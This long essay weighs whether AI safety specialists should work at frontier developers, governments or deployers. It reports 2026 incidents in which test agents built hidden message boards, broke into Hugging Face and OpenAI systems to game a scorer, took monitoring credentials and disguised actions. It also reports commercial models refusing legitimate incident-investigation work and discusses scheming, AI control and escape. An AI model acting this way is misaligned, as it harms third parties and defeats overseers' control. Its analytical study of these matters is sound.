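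Deployers that build safety competence by giving existing staff AI duties mostly bear the burden themselves. When a bank adds AI to a privacy lawyer's duties, for example, no frontier developer loses a researcher, but the bank's privacy work may suffer. Privacy teams are already shrinking. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its State of Privacy 2026 report and found a median team of five, down from eight a year earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*, teams respond by retraining colleagues from other departments and using more contractors.

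This survey is the best evidence against the rivalry premise, but it has weaknesses. A privacy association ran it, so it probably reached a lot of privacy staff and may exaggerate their share of the work. It is also old, as Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*, a software vendor's account of the report, dates it to spring 2024, before many organisations had given AI agents access to their systems.

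A more serious problem is that an organisation can work on AI governance without being competent in safety. It can truthfully say it is working on governance if it has a written policy and a list of the AI tools it uses, even if nobody there would recognise a goal hijack. In the 2025 survey, 49% of participants said that a lack of understanding of AI governance duties within their organisation was a challenge (Treasury & Risk, 2025). In an earlier survey, 31% complained of a lack of qualified AI governance professionals, according to the IAPP.

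Delcourt himself fears that paperwork is spreading faster than technical skill, and he wants deployers to acquire that skill too. Deployers now compete little with developers for staff, partly because they have not yet done so. If they did, some would start looking for the people developers want, and how much they competed would depend on whether they trained their own staff or hired specialists.

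### Three people a deployer might hire

Whether a particular hire does more harm than good can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a frontier developer would otherwise have employed this person. Let V be the harm she would prevent there, and R the harm that the developer's next-best candidate would prevent in the same post. Let D be the extra harm she prevents at the deployer, compared with whoever the deployer would otherwise have had. Leaving aside any other job she might take, total expected harm goes up when she joins the deployer if

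p × (V − R) > D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she would prevent ten units of harm at the developer and one extra unit at the deployer. If the developer's post would otherwise stay empty, R is zero, and the deployer shouldn't hire her if there is more than a 10% chance that she would have joined the developer. If the developer has another candidate who is 80% as good, V − R is only two, and the threshold rises to 50%. This is why the shortage of senior people matters so much. A developer that loses a junior can hire a similar one, so V − R is small, but a senior post may stay empty, which would make V − R large.

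An interpretability researcher who didn't work for a deployer would probably work at a frontier developer, a university or a specialist company such as Goodfire. The organisations that McAleese files under interpretability have only about 120 people, including all 40 at Anthropic, so advocates of concentration are right that losing her to a deployer would be a real loss to the field. But a hospital that reaches a model over the internet can't give her the model's weights to study. D is therefore close to zero, the hospital has little reason to offer her a job, and hardly any deployer is trying to hire researchers like her.

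A bank's model validator checks the statistical models the bank uses to set credit limits or detect fraud, and is independent of the colleagues who built them. If the bank didn't ask her to check its AI systems too, she would go on validating credit models there or at another bank, so p is close to zero for her.

The validator could in principle become useful to an independent evaluator, since her job is to find out where a model fails, but the field is hard to enter from outside. MATS Research found that employers rely on recommendations from people they know, and none of those people have worked with her. One experienced professional who tried to move into AI safety went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. As long as hiring works like this, a bank that gives the validator AI work is not taking her from an evaluator.

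The cloud security engineer is the difficult case. She has spent ten years protecting the computers that a large cloud company rents out, and both a frontier developer and a bank could use her immediately. She is close to what Chaver is looking for. Most cloud security engineers have never considered working on AI safety, and for them p is low. But a bank that advertises for an AI security specialist will attract those who already have AI experience and care about the subject, and for them p may well be above the threshold. The engineer with three offers belongs to this group. If she turns down the developer, it might find someone equally good, but such people are few and other employers want them too.

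Delcourt concedes that frontier developers pay more than deployers and compete hard for safety talent. A hospital can therefore seldom outbid a developer for someone the developer really wants, which limits the damage that deployers' ordinary recruitment can do. Government institutes are less protected because they usually can't match the pay at either a developer or a large bank, and may lose people to both.

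Higher pay doesn't stop developers from losing people to moral persuasion, however. Many people in AI safety choose a job for the good they can do and will accept a lower salary. If essays like Delcourt's convince them that a hospital needs them more, some will go there. His advice is therefore more likely than a hospital's job advertisement to cause rivalry over talent. It would cause less if he addressed it to bank validators and hospital risk officers instead of readers who are already eager to work at the major developers.

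### Whether AI relieves the shortage

This assumes that people do the work. Researchers at Anthropic have complained that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and have begun giving some of the work to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on a single problem, and did better than human researchers. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it.

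Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried the approach in August on ten kinds of model misbehaviour. These included deceiving users, flattering them (sycophancy) and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. For each failure, agents built on Anthropic's model Claude proposed data and methods for further training a target model, then used the results to improve their next attempt. They had to raise the target model's scores on several safety tests at once without reducing its general capabilities.

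The agents found improvements for all ten failures. To check that the agents had not just trained the model to pass particular tests, Chen and colleagues tried the best methods on a test the agents had not used. They also ran long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target. The improvements held up each time. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

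This is strong evidence that AI can now do some of the work for which the field has been training juniors, although it comes from the company that sells the model. The experiment covered failures that public tests already measure, so the agents always knew whether an attempt had worked. The paper describes the result as beating ideas from experienced researchers, which may not be the same as beating a team that could test and revise its ideas as often as the agents did. A second version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and its abstract claims that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualifier missing from the first version.

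Many of the most important failures have no agreed test. If a model behaves well only because it has worked out that researchers are watching, a good score on a deception test could itself be a result of deception. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects automated experiments to help a great deal, including by improving how AI systems are checked, but treats the difficulty of evaluating the results as a central obstacle. Evaluation is even harder if the AI doing the research might be scheming, that is, pursuing its own aims while pretending to cooperate. Somebody still has to decide which problems to study and whether to believe the results.

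That is senior work, and automation seems to be increasing the demand for it. The employers MATS Research interviewed said experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. The employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the judgement to direct AI systems.

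Any relief from the talent shortage will reach developers before most deployers. The agents in Chen's experiment improved a model by training it further, and a hospital that rents access to someone else's model usually can't do that in the same way. As agents take over routine experiments, developers will lose less when a junior researcher joins a hospital, but senior researchers who can tell whether the agents' results are sound will be even harder to replace.

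## Where the decisive events happen

The second premise of the misallocation argument is that decisive events concentrate at a few frontier developers and governments. This premise is hard to test, partly because an event can begin in one place and be discovered in another. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut the agents out about a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

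### The case for concentration

Very few companies can train a frontier model. Stanford HAI (2026) puts six companies in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494), OpenAI (1,481) and the Chinese companies Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). The points work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's lead of 22 over OpenAI means voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time, and its lead of 79 over DeepSeek means about 61%.

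The leaders are so close that nobody can say which will be first to build a model with some dangerous ability, but six companies are still very few compared with the thousands of organisations that deploy AI. The leaderboard is only a rough guide, because it records which chatbot people like, and that chatbot may not be the best at AI research or hacking.

These companies are also using AI to do more of their AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces code so fast that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

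Anthropic published some of that evidence in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised Claude. The estimate covers only one company, which measured its own work and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

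A share of 26% also doesn't mean that research has become much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, research would be ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when people have only a small part of the work left.

Automated research could produce a decisive event in two ways. One developer might pull so far ahead within months that neither its rivals nor any government could restrain it. Or a model with hidden aims might help train its successors and weaken the systems that monitor them, making each new model harder to check than the last. Either would happen mostly on the developer's own computers, where a hospital's safety officer couldn't see it.

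Developers also use their strongest systems before anyone else can. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that only a few employees used it. OpenAI was running the model with reduced safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. No specialist at a bank or hospital could have tested this model or limited what it was allowed to do.

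Governments belong in the premise because one company can't make another pause development. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development and verify that everyone complies. OpenAI could delay releasing its next model, Astra, but only governments could impose such a delay on every developer and punish those that ignored it.

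Governments can also demand information that others have to ask for. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena after the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. But independent investigators came at OpenAI's invitation. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the text.

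Together these steps make a strong case that some decisive events would happen at a few developers, but those may not be today's developers. According to Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which developers lead depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be the first to build AI that transforms society. If it takes until 2035, another company or a government project may have overtaken them, and China has a substantial chance of leading. If it takes until 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

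In all three scenarios the important work still happens in a few places, but someone who joins today's leading developer might find that the decisive events happen elsewhere. A government post reduces that risk if the lead passes from one American company to another, but not if it passes to China.

### Rival views of what is decisive

Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people and institutions have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, an AI system gains power mainly as organisations give it tasks and permissions, so a leap in ability inside a developer is not decisive by itself.

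They expect people to control AI much like other risky technology, with audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. They also want much of the defence against misuse to be outside the model. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

This view denies the second premise. If catastrophe requires many organisations to give AI dangerous powers, each has a chance to refuse, so competent people at deployers could do a lot to prevent it.

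The Hugging Face incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how to limit the damage better than their account of where the danger starts. The agents gained access that no organisation had decided to give them, before the main model had any customers, which doesn't fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption. But the weaknesses that let the agents in were familiar ones, including excessive permissions and reusable credentials, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's ordinary controls also often worked. For instance, the agents twice failed to enter its main production database because it accepted connections only from approved addresses.

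In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe with no single dramatic moment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm that hands its decisions to AI may outcompete one that doesn't, and AI may give a government faster and cheaper advice than its officials do. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, humanity could permanently lose its influence, because by the time people objected they would have little left to bargain with.

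No single event settles the outcome of this catastrophe, so it doesn't fit the definition of a decisive event used here. Every decisive event could happen at a few developers, as the premise claims, while humanity lost control through millions of ordinary decisions made elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that some catastrophes would begin at frontier developers. Their argument implies that we should count slow processes as decisive, as well as events.

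Even so, placing a specialist at every deployer might achieve little. A hospital's safety officer who insists that doctors keep making the triage decisions may only make the hospital more expensive than its competitors, and her caution does little good if patients and funders move to the hospitals that automate. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues discuss include measuring how much influence people still have and limiting the influence of AI across society. Most of that is work for researchers and governments, though hospitals and banks could help by recording which decisions they have handed over to AI. As in the earlier worked example, even a great deal of harm at deployers would not justify sending specialists there if reducing it took too many of them.

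Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, doubts in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that anyone will solve safety once and for all. He says people are already putting AI to high-stakes uses, so there will be no interval in which an AI scientist could solve safety before the rest of society depends on advanced AI, as some researchers hope. He expects safety to resemble computer security, with many layers of protection, and considers detecting failures more important than preventing every one. He argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence if the people who control well-behaved AI systems keep more resources than it has.

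Barak can accept that the first serious failure will happen at a frontier developer, but he disputes that it must be decisive, since others may be able to detect and contain it. On his view, safety staff outside the developers are more valuable, though only if they have tools good enough to respond.

After intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems, its staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions and turned to commercial AI models for help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, which helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days.

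### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are as available to attackers as they are to Hugging Face, which is a serious problem for the second premise. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Stanford HAI found that the leading closed model outperformed the leading open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024 but still a small gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

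Suppose a frontier developer trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and its safety staff prevent customers from using it that way. If another company releases an equally capable open-weight model four months later, the staff have delayed this danger by four months. The delay could be valuable if governments use it to strengthen their defences, but the developer can't stop anyone from misusing the other company's model. A catastrophe that anybody with a capable model could cause might therefore begin almost anywhere.

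However, a handful of companies still decide whether to publish the weights. Someone might cause the harm from a rented flat, but they couldn't have done it without the release. Releasing a dangerous enough model might therefore be the decisive event, just as the theft of one might be. A safety specialist who persuaded the company to test the model properly before publishing it could matter more than a thousand specialists at hospitals. Open-weight models thus add more places where a catastrophe could start than places where someone could prevent it. Cyberattacks are different, because a hospital can at least protect its own computers.

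Four months is also a long time when being first matters. A developer that automates its research might use that lead to get much further ahead, and an AI could escape control inside the company months before anyone else had a comparable system. Comparisons of released models also understate the gap. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, the developer's lead is seven months.

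### What happened in 2026

The clearest evidence so far on whether the premise holds comes from a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of developers' tests, starting with OpenAI's.

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. During training runs in May and June, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another, the first on 12 May, and to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but the people on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

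OpenAI acted only after the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service on 4 July. Its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service by 8 July, which also happened to wipe the message board. The leaders of the response didn't understand that agents had been communicating on a large scale. The agents had a new message board the same day tests resumed.

The resumed test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board and that about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was marked.

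Hugging Face's AI tools detected the intrusion by combining several weak signals. But the alert wasn't marked as critical, so nobody called the security staff at once, and the company lost time. The agents had been inside its network for about two and a half days when staff shut down the affected service and cut off their access. The agents had taken credentials and gained control of several groups of servers, but the only customer content they had reached was a set of answers to cybersecurity challenges. METR's investigators couldn't explain why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so Hugging Face's defenders may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack.

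Hugging Face shut the intruders out of its systems without knowing who was behind the attack. It could not switch off the agents, which then turned to attacking OpenAI's own research network until 19 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked as an ordinary customer whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its own systems, and the company began stopping the test. On 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

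That discovery led to others. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 24 July Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. It told the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. PBS reports that the earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Axios reports that Meta has also said one of its models attacked real systems during testing.

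| Incident | Where it began | Who noticed | Who stopped it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | Training runs at OpenAI, 12 May | An OpenAI team in late May, then OpenAI's monitoring on 27 June | OpenAI, which wiped the board by chance while repairing an outage | About eight weeks, and the agents rebuilt it at once |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | A test at OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out | About two and a half days inside its network |
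| Break-in at OpenAI's research network | Tests at OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring, 19 July | OpenAI, 19–20 July | About a week |
| Break-ins at three organisations | Tests of Anthropic's models, the earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | About three months for the earliest |

All four incidents began while a developer was training or testing its own models. This supports the argument that danger can arise before any deployer has the model. But it doesn't show that most AI incidents begin at developers, because developers keep detailed logs of their tests and were under pressure to publish what they found. A bank whose AI agent deletes the wrong records may tell nobody, and then the incident won't appear in a list of published ones.

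The developers' record on detection is weaker. OpenAI's staff saw the early signs but didn't recognise how serious they were, and Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own network a week before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models now have so many abilities that one can lose track of any single one (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Outsiders can't be relied on to detect attacks either. At least two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had missed the break-in, and many deployers, unlike Hugging Face, have no security team that can run a large AI model on its own machines.

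In these published accounts, governments did little until the attacks were over. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and the Alabama subpoena came more than a month after the attack. The second premise therefore applies to governments mainly because of powers they could use in future, such as ordering a pause.

### What near misses can show

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". None of these incidents was decisive, since the companies regained control and the damage was limited. The more closely a catastrophe would resemble them, the better evidence they are about where a decisive event would happen.

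Counting them tells us very little. Let q be the probability that an incident of this kind turns into an irreversible catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face and the three found by Anthropic make four that did not. If they were independent, the probability of four harmless outcomes would be

(1 − q)⁴

This stays above 5% until q reaches about 0.53, so four lucky outcomes out of four would not be very surprising even if each incident had an even chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody thinks the risk was anything like that high, but the reasons come from the details of the incidents, not their number.

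Some of those details are reassuring. The agents were working towards a good score on a test, and destroying data or hiding for years would not have improved it. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agent only ever requested simulations of destructive commands to the cloud service. OpenAI's staff also removed the agents from its network within hours of investigating the alert. By 23 July they had shut down the research model's family, except for one version that turned up on 29 July.

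Other details show that the incident could easily have been worse. Agents had tried to disguise their actions from the automated scorer, and METR found small-scale examples in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An agent could use the same skill to deceive human investigators. The agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring, according to Axios, although the monitoring still caught them. OpenAI found that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. A later model trained in a similar way might behave the same way and be more capable.

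Nobody has established what the agents would have done with different aims or fewer obstacles, which is the most important question for judging the danger. METR thinks a full investigation should find out whether agents would have been willing to do something more severe under other circumstances, and The Decoder reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR spent six days at OpenAI and did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the break-in at OpenAI's own network.

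That last break-in is probably the best guide to a decisive event, although the attack on Hugging Face attracted more attention. An AI system trying to gain lasting control of a developer would have good reason to leave other companies alone, because any organisation it attacked might raise the alarm. It would try to stay on the developer's computers, interfere with monitoring and influence the next model. Hugging Face could detect the agents only because they had entered its network. From 13 to 19 July, while the agents were moving through OpenAI's network, outsiders had at most a few traces of the earlier attack, and only OpenAI's staff could see what the agents were doing.

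## What one more safety person can change at a frontier developer or in government

The third premise of the misallocation argument is that one more safety person at a frontier developer or in government lowers expected harm more than one elsewhere would. This depends a good deal on the job and on who runs the company. When OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents' message board, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one more person with good judgement on call might have stopped the test. But other staff had already seen the board and the company still hadn't grasped what it meant, so one more person might equally have changed nothing.

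### What an insider can do

An insider at a frontier developer can study unreleased models. Chughtai, who wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* shortly before joining a frontier developer's safety team, expects this access to help most with testing for dangerous abilities and with experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can try out remedies. Insiders also have far more computing power. One commenter on his post, who works at a developer, thought the in-house software for experiments was no great help and said the most productive people avoid it. Another replied that the computing power per researcher is so high that people can run more small experiments as well as bigger ones. This second commenter recalled that some whole teams at Microsoft had less computing power than a student can rent.

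An insider can also get a safeguard into use. Chughtai explains that an outsider's idea has an effect only if somebody at the developer reads it, thinks it good enough to change what they are doing, and applies it. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, one idea in eight reaches a model. An insider's managers are supposed to make the case for her work to whoever runs the model, so she faces fewer steps.

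Chughtai observes that most of the promising approaches to AI safety began outside frontier developers, which adopted them once they looked useful. His latest example is AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of a model without trusting it, which Redwood Research pioneered. A developer would be slow to adopt such methods without staff who can understand them, but if it already has a hundred such people, one more adds little.

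Third, an insider might influence the decision to release a model. She can supply the test results and argue about what they mean. Chughtai warns that changing a whole company's priorities is probably far harder than newcomers expect. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) likewise advises against taking a job mainly for the chance to sway the company's culture or decisions.

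Safety work at one company can occasionally influence others, though. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which set out the safeguards the company's models would need as they became more capable. It seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year, so a few people drafting a document at one company may have affected three. The effect may not last, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy that becomes inconvenient.

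The security engineer's job at the developer depends less on winning such arguments. Even a company that doubts AI will ever be dangerous doesn't want a competitor to steal its model. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, but it doesn't think the same is true of most jobs at these companies.

### Ten people at a careless developer

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks safety staff could do a great deal of good even at a company that hardly wants them. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a developer in a hurry, whose leaders claim to take the risks of AI seriously but don't. Ten of its employees are seriously worried about misalignment, the risk that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended. They have few allies, and the company keeps them only while that is less trouble than firing them.

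Anything these ten people do must use few resources and cause colleagues little inconvenience. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. They could gather evidence of danger to show their managers, install measures that make it harder for an AI to escape, and do research towards a model they could trust with further safety work. He thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, and that outsiders should prepare methods for them that need few resources.

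This standard is much lower than the one he would like. He describes a really cautious developer as one that would want less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in the first year of use, and less than a 5% chance even if the systems tried quite hard to escape. He doubts that competition will let many developers be so careful.

Several commenters thought even the modest version was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, said almost no useful safety measures leave everyone else's work undisturbed, because production systems are complicated and people resist any change that might break them. He made a partial exception for reviewing records of what AI agents have done, which he thought would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much. He also doubted the 3%. Ten people out of a thousand researchers would get 1% if it were divided by headcount, but he guessed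 they would get about 0.3%, because their managers would value their work less than other people's.

He added that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. A defender of the scenario agreed that some of the ten would need determination and political skill that are unusual in the field. Fellowship programmes don't select for these qualities, so a placement at a careless developer may suit few of the available people.

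Shlegeris says his argument doesn't apply to Anthropic. Many people there would already try to put reasonable safety methods into practice, so he thinks one more adds far less. A rough formula shows when he would be right. Let s be the extra chance that somebody builds a needed safeguard because the newcomer is there, u the chance that the company then uses it, and H the harm it would prevent. Then:

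harm prevented by the newcomer = s × u × H

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that s is 10% at a careless developer with ten safety people and 1% at a well-staffed one with hundreds, and that the well-staffed developer has a 60% chance of using the safeguard. If H is the same at both, the newcomer prevents 0.6% of H at the well-staffed developer and 10% × u of H at the careless one. She does more good at the careless one if u, the chance that it uses what she builds, is above 6%.

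The commenters are in effect saying that u might be lower than that. Shlegeris proposes choosing measures that hardly anybody minds. This raises u, but such measures may also prevent less harm. For example, reading an agent's records the next morning won't stop it from stealing something overnight.

Anthropic's staff could still help the careless developer without working there. If the careless company is in the lead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research the leader can copy over making their own systems safer. A new researcher at Anthropic might then do more good by publishing her work than by installing safeguards at Anthropic. The security engineer can't help in this way, because she can't protect a competitor's model weights while working at Anthropic.

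### Crowding at Anthropic

Nobody has a good measure of how crowded Anthropic is. One participant in a forum debate claimed that it employs more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has supplied many of the field's recruits. Another participant was sceptical, especially if the total included people in non-technical jobs. The first put the figure at around 55% and said it came from spreadsheets compiled over several years and checked with other people.

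A "talent-weighted" answer gives more weight to abler people, so it depends on private judgements of who is able. Effective altruists are also only part of the field. Glass.ai examined four developers and counted about a third of their safety staff at Anthropic, which is still a large share for one company.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that the company may already be absorbing too much of the field's talent. He mentions several dangers, including that people in one place come to think alike, that fewer of them are willing to criticise their employer, and that some would be more useful elsewhere. He concludes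 that his own job is notably better done at Anthropic, but that he is otherwise "mostly just biting the bullet" on these concerns.

Much of Carlsmith's post is harshly critical of Anthropic, his new employer. He believes the technology such companies are building has at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan to prevent this. He still expects the company to do more good than harm. One commenter said the post read like a full justification for not working there. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently.

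His reasons are better than they look in summary, but they apply to few other people, and not to someone who would be the fortieth person on a team doing familiar work. Only companies that train models get to write such a document, every copy of the model is meant to follow it, and few people have spent years thinking about the philosophical problems it raises. He admits that the document may do little to reduce the worst risks, because a model trying to take over would probably be disobeying it already.

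Carlsmith also says he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would seriously hurt its business. That caution is sensible when estimating u. A safeguard that takes a few engineers' time may have a 60% chance of adoption, while a proposal to stop selling the company's best model has a much smaller chance.

A new hire's effect also depends on how easily the developer could replace them. Chughtai notes that far more people want to join these safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the next candidate may be almost as good. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of such arguments, because a job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the runner-up, and because high salaries and fast hiring suggest developers are short of people. Both can be right, since junior staff are easier to replace than senior staff.

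One of Chughtai's commenters argued that replaceability is a reason to join. If a person who worries about AI declines the offer, the job goes to somebody who probably worries less, and the person who declined may not find funding to work on safety at all. This argument is persuasive for a researcher with a single offer, but weak for the engineer, who can easily get two other safety jobs.

### The case against joining any developer

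Some people in the field think nobody should take any job at a frontier developer. They argue that these companies mainly speed up progress towards AI that no one knows how to make safe, and that the companies' safety research often contributes to this. The usual example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers think of this as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. On this view, a safety researcher may hasten the danger while improving the company's reputation.

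The critics also think she would have little power to compensate for this. She would have to win influence in a company under pressure to move fast, and keep her own judgement while her colleagues encouraged her to be optimistic and her shares gave her a financial reason to be. She might hope to act as a whistleblower, but the most sensitive information would go to more senior people. She would probably get only one chance to blow the whistle, and might wait too long for unmistakable evidence.

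Defenders reply that even a tiny improvement in the odds would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. Suppose the developers have a 20% chance of learning to align superintelligent AI, and she raises it to 20.01%. Whether that is worth doing depends on what else her work affects. Say that independent researchers, given enough time, have an 80% chance of finding the solution themselves, that the two efforts succeed or fail independently, and that one success is enough. The overall chance is then

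1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 84%

Her 0.01 percentage points help only in the 20% of cases where the independent researchers fail, so they raise the total chance of success by 0.002 points. If she also makes AI arrive sooner, the independent researchers have less time. Their failure matters in the 80% of cases where the developers fail, so a drop of 0.0025 points in their chance of success cancels out her contribution. If the developers had the 80% chance of success and the independent researchers the 20%, it would take a drop of 0.04 points, sixteen times as much.

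The disagreement is therefore largely about who is likely to solve the problem. Critics who think the developers are only pretending to try will see joining them as harmful on almost any assumptions. People who expect the solution to look like ordinary work on large models, with a lot of computing power, will think it odd to stay away.

80,000 Hours takes a middle position on working at frontier developers. It recommends avoiding work whose main effect is to accelerate transformative AI, which it thinks rules out most jobs at these companies, including sales and fundraising as well as building better models. But it considers some of their jobs in safety research, policy and information security to be among the most valuable anywhere. It advises anyone who takes one to keep friends outside the company and be financially able to leave.

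80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024, so its rankings of particular companies are out of date. Its distinction between jobs is less dated. Under that distinction, the objection about acceleration applies strongly to research that makes models more useful and rather weakly to the engineer, who would work on preventing theft.

The critics would mostly send talented people to policy organisations, government institutes and independent evaluators, rather than to deployers such as the hospital. This still counts as concentration in the sense used here. If they are right, safety people are going to the wrong organisations within a small group.

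### When staff and leaders disagree

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a fair test of what capable insiders can achieve when their leaders lose interest. The company set up the team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and publicly promised it 20% of its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, several senior members left in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support, reportedly in part because OpenAI had not provided that computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

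Those researchers started from a stronger position than Shlegeris's ten. They had seniority and a public promise but still did not get the computing power they needed, so another researcher on the team would not have helped much. One of Shlegeris's commenters suspected that 3% of a developer's computing power would be more than Superalignment ever received.

People who know the field disagree about why safety staff leave. Shlegeris said that most of those he spoke to found their company very unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Others thought that staying hadn't been a real option. The reason matters to anyone considering the vacant post. If the last person left because of a bad atmosphere, a thicker-skinned successor might do well, but if managers had blocked all useful work, she would do no better. Shlegeris usually advises against leaving a developer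 with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on the person's skills.

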